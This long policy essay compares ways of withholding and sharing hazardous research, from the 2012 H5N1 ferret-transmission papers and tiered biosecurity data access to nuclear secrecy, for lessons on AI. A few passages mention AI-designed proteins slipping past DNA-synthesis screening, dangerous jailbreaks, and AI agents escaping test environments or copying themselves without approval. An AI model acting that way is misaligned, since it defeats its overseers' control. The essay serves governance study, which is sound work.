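Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how the board reviewed the bird flu papers. The first members received the papers by courier in October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The board then deliberated for five and a half weeks, including more than 24 hours of conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of cutting scientific papers but decided the experiments were too easy to repeat.

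On 21 November the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone copy the work. Its members called this unprecedented for the life sciences in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

The board wanted some people to have the details, since public health laboratories could use them to check whether wild viruses were acquiring the same mutations. *Science* and *Nature*, the journals that had received the papers, agreed to consider cutting the details only if flu researchers could still get the full results, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). American officials began looking for a way to give them access. In January, leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause in this kind of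 experiment to allow time for discussion, and it eventually lasted about a year.

### Why nobody could send the full text

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, the journals' editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security, then tried to plan how to get the omitted parts to the right people.

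Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a veterinary laboratory in Vietnam needed the list of mutations and, if so, send it securely and make sure the laboratory kept it secret. No organisation had this job, and the group saw no quick way to create one. It also noted that a knowledgeable scientist could probably guess what was missing, because the research teams had used standard methods. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

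Most participants preferred full publication, but CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the work, did not support it. The group was not especially neutral, since many of its members were flu researchers. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that WHO also had to protect a fragile agreement on sharing viruses.

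One of the political obstacles was the 2011 agreement on how countries would share flu samples through WHO, which had taken years of argument to reach. Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, might reasonably have asked why it should share viruses if an American board could keep the resulting research from it.

Selective release also faced legal obstacles. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick system for it. A health ministry that received the secret pages might have had to give them to anyone who asked. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

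The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It heard a classified security briefing and learned from Fouchier that the altered virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The voting members present unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper but split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future, that they might improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would still help an attacker right away. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of it soon, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous new strain before it spread.

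*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. By the second vote, board members could choose only between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the result doesn't show that their original plan was wrong. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

The minority and the majority agreed that governments urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive results. Redacting a paper is quick, but it protects the public only if the people who need the removed details can get them. The board redacted the papers before looking for a way to share those details, while two journals waited and newspapers covered the dispute. Sharing them would have required an organisation willing to judge requests and laws that allowed it to send the details abroad, both in place before the papers were written.

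### An export licence for a journal article

Fouchier still could not publish freely after the American decision, because the Dutch government treated the paper as an export. European law requires a licence to export information that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, and publishing a journal article sends its contents abroad. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, explains that the American dispute had surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as their only available tool.

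Fouchier at first intended to publish his H5N1 study without an export licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that the penalty could be six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence in April 2012.

The Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. It lost in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In summer 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. The government felt vindicated, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), but van der Bruggen thought the legal basis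 for licensing publications was still unclear.

Export control was a poor tool for this problem. Dutch officials could use it to delay the article, but not to get the details to a laboratory that needed them. Collins also named it among the laws that he said made selective sharing impossible.

### American rules since 2012

Many people asked in 2012 why nobody had raised the alarm before the experiments were finished. In 2004, a committee of American scientists had listed seven types of research that deserved close scrutiny, and Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work fell under at least two of them. The advisory board had urged the government in 2007 to turn such advice into rules, but scientists resisted the extra paperwork and little happened.

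On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they fund on certain dangerous organisms. Agencies could now ask for changes when a project began, which is fairer to scientists than stopping a finished paper. Keim complained that the policy did not require disinterested reviewers.

The board also tried to define which flu results should not go straight into a journal. Its draft report of November 2012 lists four signs of danger:

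- the work creates a virus that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily
- someone could cause that harm soon
- vaccines, drugs and other defences are inadequate
- misuse would need little extra information and only readily available skills and materials

A finding might warrant restriction without meeting all four signs. The board acknowledged that each requires judgement, and its 12 to 6 vote shows how much experts can disagree over the same evidence. The third sign is also why a restriction need not be permanent. For example, scientists might hold back a result until a vaccine is widely available.

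American policy has changed direction several times since. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including a shipment of live anthrax, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could make flu and two coronaviruses more dangerous. The government ended the pause in 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. In 2024 it announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order calling for a replacement within 120 days.

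NIH (2025) then ended its support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways, in countries of concern and other countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended funding for such research elsewhere. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that American dual-use policy still binds only institutions that accept government grants. A private company could do the same experiments with its own money. Most of these rules govern whether scientists may do an experiment, and do little to provide the secure channel that the board asked for.

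### A tiered release that works

In October 2025 *Science* published a study that did have such a channel. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues had tested whether the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. This software compares each order with the genetic sequences of known toxins and pathogens.

Researchers used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and sent them to four developers of screening software. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. The developers then updated their software, and the share it missed fell to a few percent. IDT, a DNA maker that took part, puts the improved detection rate at 97%.

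The developers could repair their tools before the public learned of the weakness. The repair was incomplete, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the larger challenge will be predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has seen before.

Other researchers still needed the underlying data to check the study and build better screening. The paper is public, but anyone who wants the more sensitive material, such as the redesigned toxin sequences, has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* presents this as a new model of scientific communication. The data and code are sorted into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries up to the software that produced the sequences.

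Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts judges each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material once it no longer needs protection, and the arrangement specifies what should happen to the data if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for reviewing applications and securing the data indefinitely.

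IBBIS was willing to control access to the data, and the researchers had settled the terms before publication. The bird flu board had neither advantage in 2012. The researchers also had an easier problem, because the people who most needed their data were a handful of software developers who already had it. The bird flu details were meant for health laboratories in many countries, some of them subject to freedom-of-information laws.

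The danger may also have been smaller. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins to test in the laboratory whether current AI tools could redesign a protein so that it kept working but escaped screening. The tools could not do this reliably, and checking the results took a lot of time and skill. If these findings hold, a leak from IBBIS today would do less damage than the detection figures suggest, though the tools will presumably improve.

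The system is also young. A harder test for it will come when a competent scientist applies from a country that Western governments distrust.

### Grading data before a model learns from it

IBBIS controls access to data from a study whose team already knew the data was hazardous. Some researchers want to sort biological data much earlier, before developers use it to train AI models. Once a model has learned from a dangerous dataset, its developer can restrict the model but can't easily remove what it learned.

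Some evidence suggests that restricting access to virus data would make a difference. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two AI models for biology, left out certain virus data, and both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting them. A single developer who leaves out such data therefore achieves little if the data are freely available and anyone can download and retrain the model.

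Bloomfield and colleagues propose five *Biosecurity Data Levels*. The controls accumulate from one level to the next.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of who uses the data |
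| 2 | How animal viruses survive, evade detection or move to new hosts | Proof of identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening of users in advance, in a secure environment |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would run their programs on locked-down computers that hold the data, and a reviewer would check the results before they are released. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. The same system could stop scientists from taking away the weights of models they train on the most hazardous data. But these environments have not yet handled large AI training runs, which would need far more computing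 power.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, because NIH both funds research and oversees it. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as universities, but would cover only new data.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling access to some biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for such controls in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest a similar system of tiered access for the AI models themselves.

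The main scientific doubt is whether the levels rank data correctly by danger. They rank experimental results, such as how a mutation affects the spread of a virus, as more dangerous than genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If these models keep improving, much of the dangerous information may fall in the lower levels, and the scheme would need rewriting.

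Another worry is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that pandemic. Scientists in China and Australia released the first genome of the virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers started work within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This is sensible, but in the first week nobody may know that an outbreak is significant, so officials would need to be able to lift the restrictions before they are sure.

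The proposal also depends on other countries, since developers anywhere can train on data that any one country publishes. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this and expect agreement to be difficult.

### Sharing in return for something

Scientists and governments also restrict biological data for reasons unrelated to danger. A laboratory may want credit for its work, and a country may want a share of the vaccines that companies develop from its viruses. Two international arrangements attach conditions of this kind to sharing.

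GISAID opened in 2008 as a database for the genetic sequences of flu viruses. Many scientists had hesitated to put their sequences in fully open archives, where a richer laboratory could analyse them and publish first. GISAID is free, but users must register under their real names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not share the sequences with anyone who hasn't registered. Laboratories evidently liked these terms, since they deposited more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus there.

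GISAID's terms make it harder to check or combine results. A scientist who publishes an analysis of its data can't publish the sequences alongside it, so readers have to register to verify the work. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter that urged colleagues to put COVID-19 sequences in unrestricted archives as well.

Others complain about how GISAID uses its power over access. In March 2023 it suspended a group of scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to the first COVID-19 cases. It accused them of breaking its terms, which they denied. *Science* reported that year that other researchers had lost access without a clear explanation, and that outsiders found it hard to tell who was in charge. GISAID works only because laboratories trust it, so it needs published rules and some way to appeal its decisions.

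WHO's arrangement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, grew out of Indonesia's decision in 2007 to stop sending H5N1 samples abroad because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Countries adopted the framework in 2011. Under it, they share samples of potential pandemic flu viruses through a network of laboratories, and companies that receive the samples sign contracts to provide something in return, such as a share of their vaccines. In December 2011, WHO warned that the bird flu dispute might undermine the framework, which it said put the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits on an "equal footing".

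The framework applies only to flu, and its contracts depend on physical samples. A company that can make a vaccine from a sequence published online may never need a sample, so it may not have to sign a contract.

WHO reports that its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement is supposed to extend the bargain to other diseases and to sequence data, but members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. They failed to finish it by May 2026 and gave themselves another year.

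*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. African countries want the nations that supply samples and raw data to keep control of them and give users access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample, so people can trace where a virus or sequence came from.

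The countries disagree most about who must sign a contract, and when. More than 80 states have backed standard contracts that would apply from the moment of access. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 talks called for contracts with drug makers. The EU and other industrialised countries worry that if every researcher has to accept such terms at the start, small companies will struggle and others will get their data elsewhere.

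Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that controlling data is the wrong way to secure vaccines for poorer countries. Companies can often get the same pathogen from another source, so the threat to withhold it is weak, and proving which sequence a company used may be impossible. Conditions on data access also slow down scientists who have nothing to sell. Love would instead impose the obligation to share vaccines when a company asks a government to approve or buy its product. This is a strong argument because a company can avoid a database more easily than it can avoid its customers. But poorer countries would then depend on the governments of large markets to enforce the obligation, and many remember how those governments bought up COVID-19 vaccines.

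The September talks also covered laboratories, databases and definitions. They ended without consensus, though in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) saw some convergence. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

GISAID checks who its users are, mainly to protect the laboratories that supply data, and the annex is meant to make sharing faster. Neither is designed to keep information from attackers. Countries that adopted both the annex and Bloomfield's data levels would have to decide which takes priority when a new virus is dangerous enough to restrict but has not yet caused an outbreak.

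### When access depends on location

NIH keeps sensitive health data, such as patients' genetic records, in controlled databases that scientists must apply to use. Committees of NIH staff review each request. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that this can take months, that some decisions seem arbitrary, and that scientists have little opportunity to appeal. Still, the committees can consider both the applicant and the project.

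On 4 April 2025 NIH barred all institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from these databases. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) applies the ban by the institution's location, not the researcher's nationality. A Chinese citizen at a hospital in Boston can therefore still apply, but an American at a university in Hong Kong can't.

NIH also ended projects already under way. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the databases cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health, adolescent brain development and other subjects. One of them, a collection of cancer statistics, was popular with scientists in China.

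The government wanted to keep Americans' health data from hostile states, and there is a reasonable case for restricting access by location. If the Chinese government demands a copy of the data, an honest scientist in Beijing may be unable to refuse, and an NIH committee can't protect against that by checking the scientist's record.

But the ban treats all the controlled databases alike, although a leak of cancer statistics would presumably do less harm than a leak of whole genomes. NIH could have let foreign scientists analyse the less sensitive data in a trusted research environment, without ever holding a copy. That would have cost money and would not have satisfied officials who wanted to stop helping Chinese research altogether.

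NIH has since issued security rules for human tissue and other samples, in September 2025, also to protect Americans' data from foreign adversaries (NIH, 2025). In December it proposed revising its main policy on genetic data to match the ban (NIH, 2025). A cancer researcher in Shanghai who improves their security or proposal still can't regain access without moving to an institution in another country.

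## Secrecy and sharing in the nuclear field

In 1939 physicists had to decide whether to publish results that could lead to an atomic bomb. No government had asked them to keep quiet, so they had to persuade one another. The first attempt to withhold results failed when one laboratory refused to join, but a second in 1940 largely worked.

### The fission embargo

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying in 1933 about a *chain reaction*, in which one atomic nucleus releases particles that set off others. In 1935 he proposed that scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

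In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split, a process called *fission*. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons, the particles that split further nuclei. Only two groups were doing the difficult experiment that could show whether it did, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that a cable would follow if they agreed to stop. When no cable had come after several weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi had at first answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he later agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the group's papers.

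On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals and would also send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. The journals would record the date each paper arrived, to protect the authors' credit, but delay printing. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and its backers had also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper.

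Joliot first replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", then that he would publish. He disliked secrecy on principle. His team also feared that rivals would publish first, making it harder to get money for nuclear power, and they expected copies to reach Germany anyway. An American press release had wrongly suggested that scientists in Washington had already published the main finding. As far as the French knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Szilard had added the signature of Fermi or another leading physicist.

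In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research. The French group's decision to publish had ended the secrecy scheme for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

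Until the war, the Paris and New York groups learned from each other by reading each other's papers. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's colleagues, called this "a kind of collaboration by publication" in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II*. The exchange stopped in September 1939, when French, British and German scientists began to withhold their work, though Americans mostly went on publishing.

#### The second attempt

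Szilard asked a new US government committee on uranium to impose secrecy, but an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia's George Pegram then persuaded a furious Fermi not to publish how few neutrons carbon absorbs. The result meant cheap graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor, which made a chain reaction much easier to achieve.

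German physicists measured carbon's neutron absorption later in 1940, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, agrees with Weart that the withheld American measurement might have significantly changed the German programme. This is unusually good evidence that withholding a result can help, because publication would have corrected a specific mistake.

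The embargo still had a gap. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element suitable for a bomb, later called plutonium. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, because they had not connected their work with fission. Protests from other physicists helped settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already proposed a committee to review papers before publication, and within a few weeks it controlled what American fission researchers could publish. Journal editors sent Breit their fission papers. The committee approved the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones only to a few researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates.

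Breit's committee had advantages that a similar committee for AI would lack. The war had persuaded physicists that secrecy was necessary, and a few editors controlled which of their papers were published. AI researchers can post a paper online without an editor, and anyone can test a commercially available model. The closest AI equivalent to the carbon measurement is perhaps a training method that only one company knows to be effective, and companies already keep such methods secret for commercial reasons.

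#### What the silence revealed

American scientists made little effort to conceal that they were withholding research. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that nuclear articles had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the West was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

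The missing articles probably mattered less than Soviet spies did. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian says that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, although the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Rudolf Peierls had also published a paper in Britain, after some hesitation, that helped Soviet physicists calculate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of material.

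An AI safety institute could reveal what it is hiding by withholding results, as the physicists did. If it tests 20 models for biological risk and withholds only the two alarming results, anyone who notices the gaps knows which two models to try. If it also withholds eight harmless results chosen at random, only two of the ten gaps indicate a dangerous model, but other scientists lose eight results they could safely have had.

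### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called *Restricted Data*, which covered nearly all information about atomic weapons, the material for them, and the use of that material for power. Quist explains that such information is "born classified". The law makes a new finding secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has judged it dangerous, and it stays secret until officials decide to release it.

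Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but Congress found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet spying then strengthened the case for secrecy. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a Senate committee added a strict secrecy provision in April 1946. However, APS News (2024) quotes a 1946 statement that the army wanted to make scientific information "generally available" where this would not endanger security.

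A rival plan would have controlled the bomb by controlling nuclear materials instead of information. Scarce materials did help limit who could build a bomb, though less than American officials hoped. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Holloway notes that the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in East Germany the next year. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model. But a thief who copies the finished weights doesn't need to train the model.

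The Act also applied to private citizens. A person without a security clearance who discovered Restricted Data had no right to possess it. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies at the government's request because of an article about the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from printing another article on the subject. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that its author had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

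A similar law for AI would be even harder to enforce. Few people in 1946 could have discovered anything important about plutonium at home, but anyone with an internet connection might stumble on a dangerous jailbreak. If the jailbreak were secret from birth, that person might break the law by reporting it to the developer.

#### What the Act did to Britain

British scientists had worked on the American bomb under a wartime agreement that most of Congress knew nothing about. The Atomic Energy Act cut off their access to American nuclear information in August 1946. Britain decided a few months later to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952, after repeating a good deal of work the Americans had already done.

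Congress loosened the law in 1951 to let other countries receive some information about reactors and the production of nuclear material. Before sharing it, the president needed a written recommendation from the National Security Council and had to declare in writing that the transfer would not endanger the United States. Full cooperation on weapons returned only in 1958, the year after Britain began testing thermonuclear weapons.

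The Act therefore kept American secrets from an ally that soon managed without them. It might still have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, but the main security argument for withholding the secrets from Britain was weak because Britain already knew so much. An American law that cut off the UK AI Security Institute for twelve years would do more damage, because several generations of models would become obsolete without the institute being able to test them.

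### Opening part of the field

The United States had practical reasons to release more information in the 1950s. Its companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to offer peaceful nuclear technology to friendly countries. The 1946 law had allowed officials to release Restricted Data only if this would not harm security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 permitted release that would not create an "undue risk", so officials could weigh the danger against the benefits.

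Congress also changed its mind about helping other countries. When it passed the 1946 law, it assumed that helping a country build a reactor would help it build a bomb. In the 1954 law, it still accepted that risk but relied on inspections to limit it. In August 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at a UN conference in Geneva and presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret. Holloway credits Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, with pressing for serious Soviet papers.

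#### Why governments released fusion

*Fusion*, which joins light nuclei, powers the hydrogen bomb. American, British and Soviet scientists had all been working in secret on controlling it to generate electricity. In April 1956 Kurchatov described the Soviet experiments to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. The audience learned that the Soviets had followed much the same path and run into similar problems, according to ITER's *60 years ago*.

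Western governments did not respond at once. A British minister told Parliament that the speech did not require any special acceleration in releasing information (Hansard, 1956). Some American officials suspected that it was a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets. That September the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) voted to seek a joint secrecy policy with Britain, against the wishes of its chairman, Lewis Strauss. The AEC was considering a proposal to declassify basic fusion research.

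In January 1958 British scientists announced a breakthrough with a fusion machine called Zeta, but they had misread their results. ITER's *Sixty years ago* presents the embarrassment as a strong argument against secrecy, since outside scientists could have checked the claim earlier. On 30 August Britain and the United States announced that they had declassified their fusion programmes, according to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, a report from Geneva. In September scientists from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union presented their work at a second UN conference in Geneva, which drew 5,000 people.

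Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, explains why the governments agreed. Fusion power was so far off that nobody expected to lose a commercial or military advantage soon. The Soviet Union led the field and gained prestige by showing its work, and all three countries could use fusion to improve relations. An Italian official at Geneva noticed that the Soviet delegates were open about fusion but "very tight" on every other nuclear subject.

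The rivals shared fusion research partly because fusion didn't work yet. Some AI safety research is similarly basic, such as the mathematics of how models learn, and governments could treat it the same way. But a company can build a new idea about AI into a product within months, whereas fusion remained far from practical use for decades. A government that releases AI research because it seems remote from any use may have to reconsider quickly.

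### Four ways to share under restriction

#### Safeguards inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares what material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, take samples and compare the results with the records. They also leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Inspectors may see confidential details of a plant, which the agency must protect. Other governments learn whether the agency found signs of diversion, but they don't receive the plant's designs.

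Inspectors can do this because they are looking for a physical material. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it can design its checks to detect a loss of that size. Nuclear plants also change slowly and stay in one place. Even so, inspectors missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly checked what Iraq had declared. Many countries have since agreed to give them wider access.

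AI inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from the count whether a model was dangerous. They also could not detect stolen weights the way nuclear inspectors detect missing plutonium, because a thief would copy the weights and leave the original in place. The IAEA's reporting system would transfer more easily. Inspectors could study a model in confidence and tell other governments only whether it had passed an agreed test, much as METR now publishes conclusions without all the evidence. However, METR works inside companies by invitation, while IAEA inspectors have rights under agreements that governments have signed.

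#### Reactor operators

In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening but recovered in time. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators there had not learned from the earlier incident, and they let part of the reactor melt. American companies responded by founding an institute to share such lessons. After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989.

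Members of the association report mishaps to one another and send experts to review each other's plants. They keep the reviews confidential, so a plant manager can admit a mistake without making it public. They also share a strong interest in each other's safety, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an operator has fixed a problem that its peers found.

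AI companies, like nuclear plant operators, have an interest in sharing incident reports, but some of their conditions differ. A power company in Ohio rarely competes with one in Japan, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and could use each other's incident reports to catch up. Reactors of the same design may run for forty years, so a report about a faulty valve remains useful. A report about a failure in an AI model would have to reach other developers within weeks to be useful. AI companies could start by sharing incidents that reveal little about how they train their models, such as agents escaping from a test environment.

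#### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. The organisation preparing for it in Vienna runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles in the air. States that have signed the treaty, including those that host no station, can receive the data and the organisation's analysis. Their governments then judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

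Other users get the data on different terms:

- *Researchers* can apply for data for a particular project and sign a contract on how they will use it. They don't need the security clearances that MEDEA's scientists did.
- *Tsunami warning centres* receive data from selected stations within minutes. States agreed to this after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, since a contract for each request would be useless with a wave on its way.

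The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network collects data that are easy to share, because a seismic record doesn't help anyone build a bomb. The network also has to detect only nuclear explosions, and a country can't keep the vibrations from a large explosion within its borders. But the treaty has not entered into force, so a government can stop sending data with few consequences. Several Russian stations stopped sending data in August 2019, after a deadly accident at a Russian missile site released radiation.

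A secret AI training run sends no such signal to the neighbours. The organisation's practice of setting different terms for different users is more relevant to AI, because the terms depend on how urgently people need the data as well as who they are. If AI has just discovered a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital needs a warning that day, while a scientist who studies how the model found the flaw can wait for a contract.

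#### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for *permissive action links*, locks that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because an unauthorised explosion could have started a war that neither country wanted, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The Americans did not need to inspect Soviet weapons, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of them.

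Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could similarly share a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval. Sharing the lock is one of the most promising nuclear precedents, provided that developers can separate the safety method from the rest of the model. The lock did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI agent obey its operators might make the agent more useful, so a country could hesitate to give it to a rival.

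In 1994, American weapons scientists began working directly with their Russian and Chinese counterparts on protecting nuclear material from theft. They shared procedures and general techniques more than designs. The exchange with China ended in 1999 amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. A joint AI project could collapse over similar accusations, even if its participants had leaked nothing.

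### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Past arms treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers, because inspectors had no reliable way to confirm that a country was dismantling real warheads. Inspectors must look closely enough to detect a fake, but the country can't let them learn how the weapon works. The design is an information hazard as well as a military secret, since it could help another country build a bomb.

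*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes two general approaches to verifying warheads. The *attribute* approach measures a few properties that a warhead should have, such as the mass of its plutonium. The *template* approach compares an object with one that inspectors already accept as genuine.

Nuclear inspectors and the owner of the object being inspected can use an *information barrier*, a sealed machine that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. The machine is hard to trust because the owner might rig it to show green for a fake, or the inspectors might hide something in it that records the measurements. A secure enclave for testing AI models has the same weakness, because both sides must trust the chip.

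#### The zero-knowledge method

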